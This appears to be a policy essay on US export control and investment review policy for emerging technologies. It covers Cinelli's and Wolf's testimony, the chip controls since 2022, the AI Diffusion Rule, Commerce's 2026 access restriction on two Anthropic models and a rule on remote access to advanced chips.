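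Cinelli also recommended changes to CFIUS itself. Treasury chairs the committee, writes its regulations and chooses which agencies help lead a case. Cinelli thought this gave too little weight to the security agencies. She endorsed Senator Tom Cotton's proposal to make Defense the permanent deputy chair, and wanted agencies to decide for themselves whether to co-lead a review. She also suggested that each member write regulations describing the deals that concerned it. Pelter said he knew of no agency that had asked to take part in a review and been turned away. However, an agency can take part without having much influence on the result.

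When a company goes bankrupt, a court may sell its technology along with its other assets. Congress recognised the risk to national security in FIRRMA but did not specify how judges and CFIUS should work together. Cinelli wanted Congress to let courts consider national security in these sales and consult the Defense Department directly. She also proposed an ombudsman to look out for risky cases. She also asked CFIUS to publish non-confidential details of deals that the parties had already announced, as its annual reports had done until 2008.

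She also listed questions for further study, including whether to treat emerging and foundational technologies like certain nuclear data, which is "born restricted" under the Atomic Energy Act and stays restricted until officials move it to different controls. In her oral statement, she said she thought this approach could work for both exports and investment.

Applied to AI, this could mean controlling a new training method from the day someone invented it. That would be a much broader "catch" than anything in the current rules, and Cinelli didn't explain how university researchers or companies with foreign engineers would cope. Later in the hearing she suggested time limits on such controls as a possible compromise, which would help, although AI can change a lot in a year.

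Cinelli also asked whether the idea of "dual use" still made sense when the government relied so heavily on commercial technology. A more modest question concerned the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a statistical agency within Commerce that collects data on investment into and out of the United States but may not share it with other agencies for regulatory purposes. Letting it share the data would give officials some of the visibility she wanted without requiring new licences.

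### What "national security" should mean

Wolf thought the biggest problem was that nobody had said what the new controls were for. Experts can work out which parts and know-how go into building a missile, but they can't do the same for "artificial intelligence". Officials could also have many goals in controlling it, such as preventing human rights abuses or keeping a technological lead. He said no one could judge whether BIS was too slow or too fast until the administration chose its goals. He also asked for more money and for staff who understood commercial technology.

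Cinelli preferred not to fix a definition of "national security". She recalled a commanding officer who told her that it was whatever the mission required, and she pointed out that even a safety pin can be a weapon. Wolf didn't want Congress to fix one either. He wanted a senior official to announce the goals, as Defense Secretary Robert Gates had done for an earlier reform. Cinelli agreed that some guidance from Congress would help.

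Wolf had the better argument here. Cinelli herself told the commission that a company needs to know what it must comply with and when, which is hard if the answer depends on each agency's mission. A stated goal would also have given Scissors the measure of progress that Pelter couldn't provide.

### The bill to move export controls to the Defense Department

On 28 October 2022, Representatives Jim Banks, Robert Wittman and Gregory Steube introduced H.R. 9241, the Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act. The bill would have moved Commerce's export control powers to the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Defense Department agency. On 7 November, Morgan Lewis published *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022), a note credited to Cinelli.

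According to WorldECR's *Commerce ‘inept’ at reconciling security and trade needs* (2022), the bill's findings stated that there had been "little progress" on emerging and foundational technologies since 2018 and that Commerce could not reconcile security with trade. They also stated that BIS approved almost every application for exports to China and had done nothing to restrict foundational technologies.

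According to the note, another finding was that BIS had put only 70 parties on the Entity List, although tens of thousands of Chinese organisations might qualify as military end users. The number must refer to something else, because Pelter had told the commission a year earlier that the Entity List had about 420 Chinese entries, while the separate Military End-User List had 73. That list isn't meant to be complete, and exporters may need a licence for military buyers who aren't on it. The finding therefore made BIS look less active than it was. The bill also came in the same month as BIS's new controls on advanced chips.

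In its note, Morgan Lewis argued that the Commerce Control List is so detailed that it is out of date as soon as Commerce publishes it, and that the detail shows adversaries which technologies worry the government. The note repeated the "catch and release" criticism and said that licence applications were statistically insignificant compared with the millions of exports each year. It said the bill "may address" these problems but doubted that the bill would pass.

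Moving the list to another department wouldn't have made it shorter or less technical, because exporters would still have needed parameters they could check. The small share of exports that need a licence is hard to interpret because most exports are presumably harmless. The bill also went well beyond Cinelli's 2021 advice, which would have left Commerce's powers in place. It barred Commerce's senior executives from moving to the new agency, so Defense would have taken on the work without some of the people who knew it best.

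Some trade lawyers saw no need for the change. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* questioned the motives behind the bill on the principle of "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The House referred the bill to three committees the day it was introduced, and the ProPublica and Congress Docket pages, both titled *Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022* (2022), show no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

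## Chip and AI controls since 2022 and Cinelli's case for a single control list

BIS released its first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, three weeks before the House bill to strip Commerce of its export control powers. They restricted exports to China of supercomputers, chips used to train AI systems, and equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The controls covered some chips made abroad with American technology or tools.

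BIS chose not to use Section 1758 for these controls. In the rule, it cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions and noted that a Section 1758 rule would have included a comment period. BIS avoided that step, which Congress had added, by using its ordinary powers. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called the choice ironic because these were BIS's first major unilateral controls on the kind of technology the section was written for. The choice made little difference for CFIUS, because BIS controls the chips for regional stability reasons, which makes them critical technologies anyway.

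The aim of the controls had changed too. In September 2022 National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. For those technologies, this ended the "run faster" policy that Cinelli had blamed for "catch and release". Wolf had complained in 2021 that nobody would say what the new controls were for, but by 2024 he thought the goals had been "relatively coherent" for a year and a half.

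### The case study of May 2024

Cinelli returned to the commission on 23 May 2024 and used the chip rules as a case study (Cinelli 2024, *Testimony of Giovanna M. Cinelli*). She again spoke for herself, and Wolf was on the same panel.

Cinelli said that in October 2022 BIS created new classification codes and licence requirements, and placed more duties on Americans who supported advanced chip work. Exporters also had to find out what a Chinese facility was doing, which is difficult if one site makes both advanced and older chips. In comments to BIS, companies called the rule vague and hard to apply.

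BIS revised the controls in October 2023. It moved the new codes into existing ones, answered questions about what Americans could do, and added licence requirements. Cinelli treats that month's two rules, one on chips and one on manufacturing equipment, as a single rule. BIS changed the rules again in April 2024. According to Cinelli, it restored restrictions on items the earlier rules had left out, adjusted technical parameters, and updated its licensing policy for some destinations, including Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Updates Rules on Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes this round as correcting "inadvertent errors" and mentions changes to licence exceptions for products such as the masks used in the most advanced chip printing.

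A company that classified a product under one of the new codes in 2022 might therefore have had to reclassify it a year later and check it again six months after that. Cinelli thought the burden was worst when BIS put controls back on items it had excluded, because a company could have arranged its sales around the exclusion. She gave no estimate of the costs.

Her criticism fits the April 2024 changes well, but the October 2023 revision less well. Wolf's account of that revision is mostly about new policy. After a year's review, BIS covered many more kinds of AI chip, required licences for shipments to countries from which chips might be diverted to China, and extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Some of these changes would have been needed even if the 2022 rules had been drafted more carefully.

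Cinelli says that Japan and the Netherlands also tightened their controls on chip-making equipment in "mid-2024", which can't be right, since she was speaking in May of that year. The date is probably a slip, because she puts these measures before the October 2023 rule. Wolf dates both to the summer of 2023, citing the Dutch official gazette for that year and a Japanese ministry document from May 2023. The correct date matters to Cinelli's argument because it shows that the allies acted within a year of the first American rule. Wolf says the October 2023 changes mostly brought the American equipment list into line with theirs.

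BIS continued to revise the rules after she testified. In December 2024 it published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. In January 2025 it responded to public requests by adding procedures for checking customers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

### Too slow and too fast

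Cinelli, who had complained in 2019 and 2021 that Commerce was slow, now complained about "speedy actions that then need to be corrected". She said she understood why BIS had hurried, but she asked for rules that were "nimble, targeted, and anticipatory".

Both complaints can be right about chips. BIS named AI chips as a candidate for control in November 2018, so it had almost four years to draft thresholds and test them with engineers. Instead, it wrote the rule in a hurry and took comments afterwards. BIS had a reason not to consult at the last minute, since a published draft would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That reason was much weaker in 2019, when BIS could have asked general questions about how to measure a chip without announcing a control.

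Her formula is less convincing for AI software, because a rule that anticipates military uses usually has to be written before anyone can choose the technical parameters that would make it targeted. Cinelli didn't explain in 2024 how officials should weigh anticipating those uses against keeping the rule targeted.

Wolf suggested that officials start with a weapon or intelligence system that exists or could reasonably exist, identify its critical components, and work back to the commercial products and know-how needed to make them. The chip controls work roughly this way. Wolf told foreign audiences that the United States was controlling "the thing to make the thing" that would give China's military an advantage. But he called the AI sector "diffuse" and thought few if any people in the hearing room could answer these questions for each technology.

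### One control list

Cinelli's main proposal was a single export control list for all agencies. An exporter may currently have to check the Commerce Control List, the State Department's munitions list and separate nuclear lists. Misclassifying an item affects every later decision. According to Cinelli, the two most common mistakes in BIS's civil enforcement cases are misclassification and failing to identify a sanctioned party.

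Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already proposed a single control list and a single licensing agency in 2010. The government then moved many less sensitive military items to Commerce's list but never merged the lists.

A merged list would save exporters some searching, and two agencies would be less likely to describe the same item differently. But each entry would still have to show which law applied, unless Congress also merged the laws on arms, nuclear exports and dual-use items. A merged list would also do little for unlisted EAR99 items. Cinelli's examples include a "tactical" digital camera with GPS and software that recognises gestures from sensor data. She says companies often can't find out how the government has classified such items. A public database of past rulings would address that problem more directly, without legislation on the scale a merged list would need.

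Wolf was more worried about differences between countries' controls. Russia could block new controls at Wassenaar, so Britain, France, Spain and Japan had started to adopt their own on quantum computing and chip-making items. He welcomed this, but compliance was harder because the national lists didn't match exactly, which a single American list would not change.

It also wouldn't make up for the lack of matching controls in other countries. Wolf said no ally restricted its citizens from servicing advanced Chinese chip factories or applied the American Entity List to its own exports. He expected the controls that allies shared to be quite effective, but thought these unilateral controls were "quickly becoming ineffective". He admitted he was relying on anecdotes and impressions, and said BIS itself didn't have the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

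He did agree with Cinelli about complexity, calling the latest rules among the most complex export controls ever published. He also noted that BIS's budget for training exporters hadn't grown to match. More training would probably help companies sooner than a new list, though the rules would remain just as complicated.

### A definition of AI, sanctioned parties and reasons

Cinelli cited the lack of a common definition of AI as an example of the inconsistency that a single list could fix. The Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office all had their own definitions. A common one would make their reports and policies easier to compare, but it would be less useful to exporters, who would still need technical parameters.

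She also wanted one list of sanctioned parties. Companies can already search the main lists together through the government's Consolidated Screening List, but the restrictions still differ from party to party. Exports to a company on the Entity List may need a licence for everything subject to the EAR or only for some items, depending on the company's entry. A merged list would have to keep those differences, or Congress would have to remove them.

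Her request for more information about subsidiaries and affiliates is stronger. She quoted the Energy Department, which had declined to compile a list of foreign officials because the list would change often and the department lacked the resources. Companies have the same problem, she said, and the government sometimes holds information it won't publish for intelligence reasons. Wolf wanted a public report on whether China's secrecy and anti-sanctions laws stopped companies and officials from checking where exports end up.

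Finally, Cinelli asked the agencies to explain their licence decisions. She said they too often simply cite "national security" or "foreign policy", so the applicant learns nothing that would help with the next application. The EAR already require BIS to give the specific considerations behind an intended denial, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. Her complaint is therefore mostly about how BIS uses that exception.

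Wolf thought critics should focus more on the licensing policies in the regulations and less on individual decisions. Those policies often contain a presumption of approval or denial, but he noted that the regulations don't define these terms. He would require the government to explain a denial when the presumption is approval, and the applicant and any supporting agencies to justify an approval when the presumption is denial. This would partly achieve what Cinelli wanted.

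Wolf also explained that BIS approves most applications because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. Disputes within the government are also rare. Of the 41,446 applications BIS processed in fiscal year 2021, 568 went to the first interagency committee and 80 to the next. The system relies on companies being able to predict BIS's decisions, which is a good argument for giving them the reasons for those decisions.

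### The end of Chevron deference

Cinelli warned that the Supreme Court might soon constrain BIS. Under the 1984 Chevron doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court was about to decide whether to keep the doctrine, in a case brought by the fishing company Loper Bright. If it limited Chevron, she said, BIS would need clear and tailored guidance from Congress.

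The Supreme Court overruled Chevron on 28 June 2024, five weeks after the hearing, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts most export control functions from that act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS can therefore usually issue a rule without first asking for comments, and an exporter generally can't bring the kind of lawsuit in which Chevron mattered most.

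The Court also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion with words such as "appropriate", and Section 1758 tells Commerce to establish "appropriate controls". So Cinelli's warning applies less to BIS than to most agencies. It still applies to some extent, because a company can argue, as one did in June 2026, that BIS acted entirely outside its statute or violated the Constitution.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and reports to Congress

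Cinelli's testimony predates all of the 2025 and 2026 measures, and she has worked for the government since March 2025. Applying her arguments to these measures therefore requires inference, and she may see them differently.

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule regulated sales of the most powerful AI chips by sorting countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to run a copy of it. A new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, unless those weights were already public.

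This gave developers a figure they could calculate, which BIS's 2018 categories had not. But the figure is a rough measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ in abilities and safeguards. BIS issued the rule without prior public comment, so it didn't go through the Section 1758 process.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied, because some parts had restated earlier guidance. This is probably a better example of unstable rules than the October 2023 revision, although it had more to do with a change of president than with hasty drafting.

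The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, enacted in August 2025, requires Commerce to report to Congress every year on applications to export controlled items to listed companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The reports serve the congressional oversight Cinelli called for in 2021, but they don't meet her 2024 request, because a company won't learn from them why BIS refused its application.

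### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reported a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

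Lawyers call this kind of notice to a single company an "is informed" letter. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was the power to set interim controls under Section 1758. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

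Section 1758 and the regulation on military-intelligence users each have a gap as a legal basis for the letter. The statute gives the interim power over technologies identified through the interagency process, which includes public notice and comment. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters work differently from licences (S&P Global, 2026). That answer is reasonable for the regulation but weak for Section 1758. The regulation, however, concerns particular countries and users, while the letter covered every foreign person.

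Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was generally not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that foreign companies could ask a model enough questions to train a copy. It replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

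An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Three days later Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that Commerce set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

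The episode shows that Section 1758 can be used quickly, which weakens Cinelli's 2021 objection that it had no procedure for urgent cases. But officials used the emergency power without first doing the slow work of identifying technologies. Anthropic knew who had signed the letter, but other developers couldn't tell what standard their models had to meet. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could work out technical parameters for the models it is worried about and place them in its temporary class, 0Y521, which Cinelli recommended for emerging technologies in 2021.

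### Remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also included AI cloud services among its candidates for control in its notice of 19 November 2018. A BIS rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

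The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so BIS didn't have to claim that every use of a cloud service is an export, a claim Commerce had come close to making in June. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse BIS's old position on cloud access.

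The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies there if the exporter reports the transactions. This exemption resembles "catch and release", except that the reports will give officials some of the visibility Cinelli wanted in 2021. A second exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, may be harder to police, because the same chips can train other models.

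BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention Section 1758. BIS put the rule into force on the day it was published, with comments due within 60 days. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. They may have to apply before BIS has answered the comments, then adapt if it changes the rule, as exporters did after October 2022. The same rule finally removed the entry for model weights from the Commerce Control List.

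The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, adopted under an executive order. Companies must still take questions about the rule to BIS.
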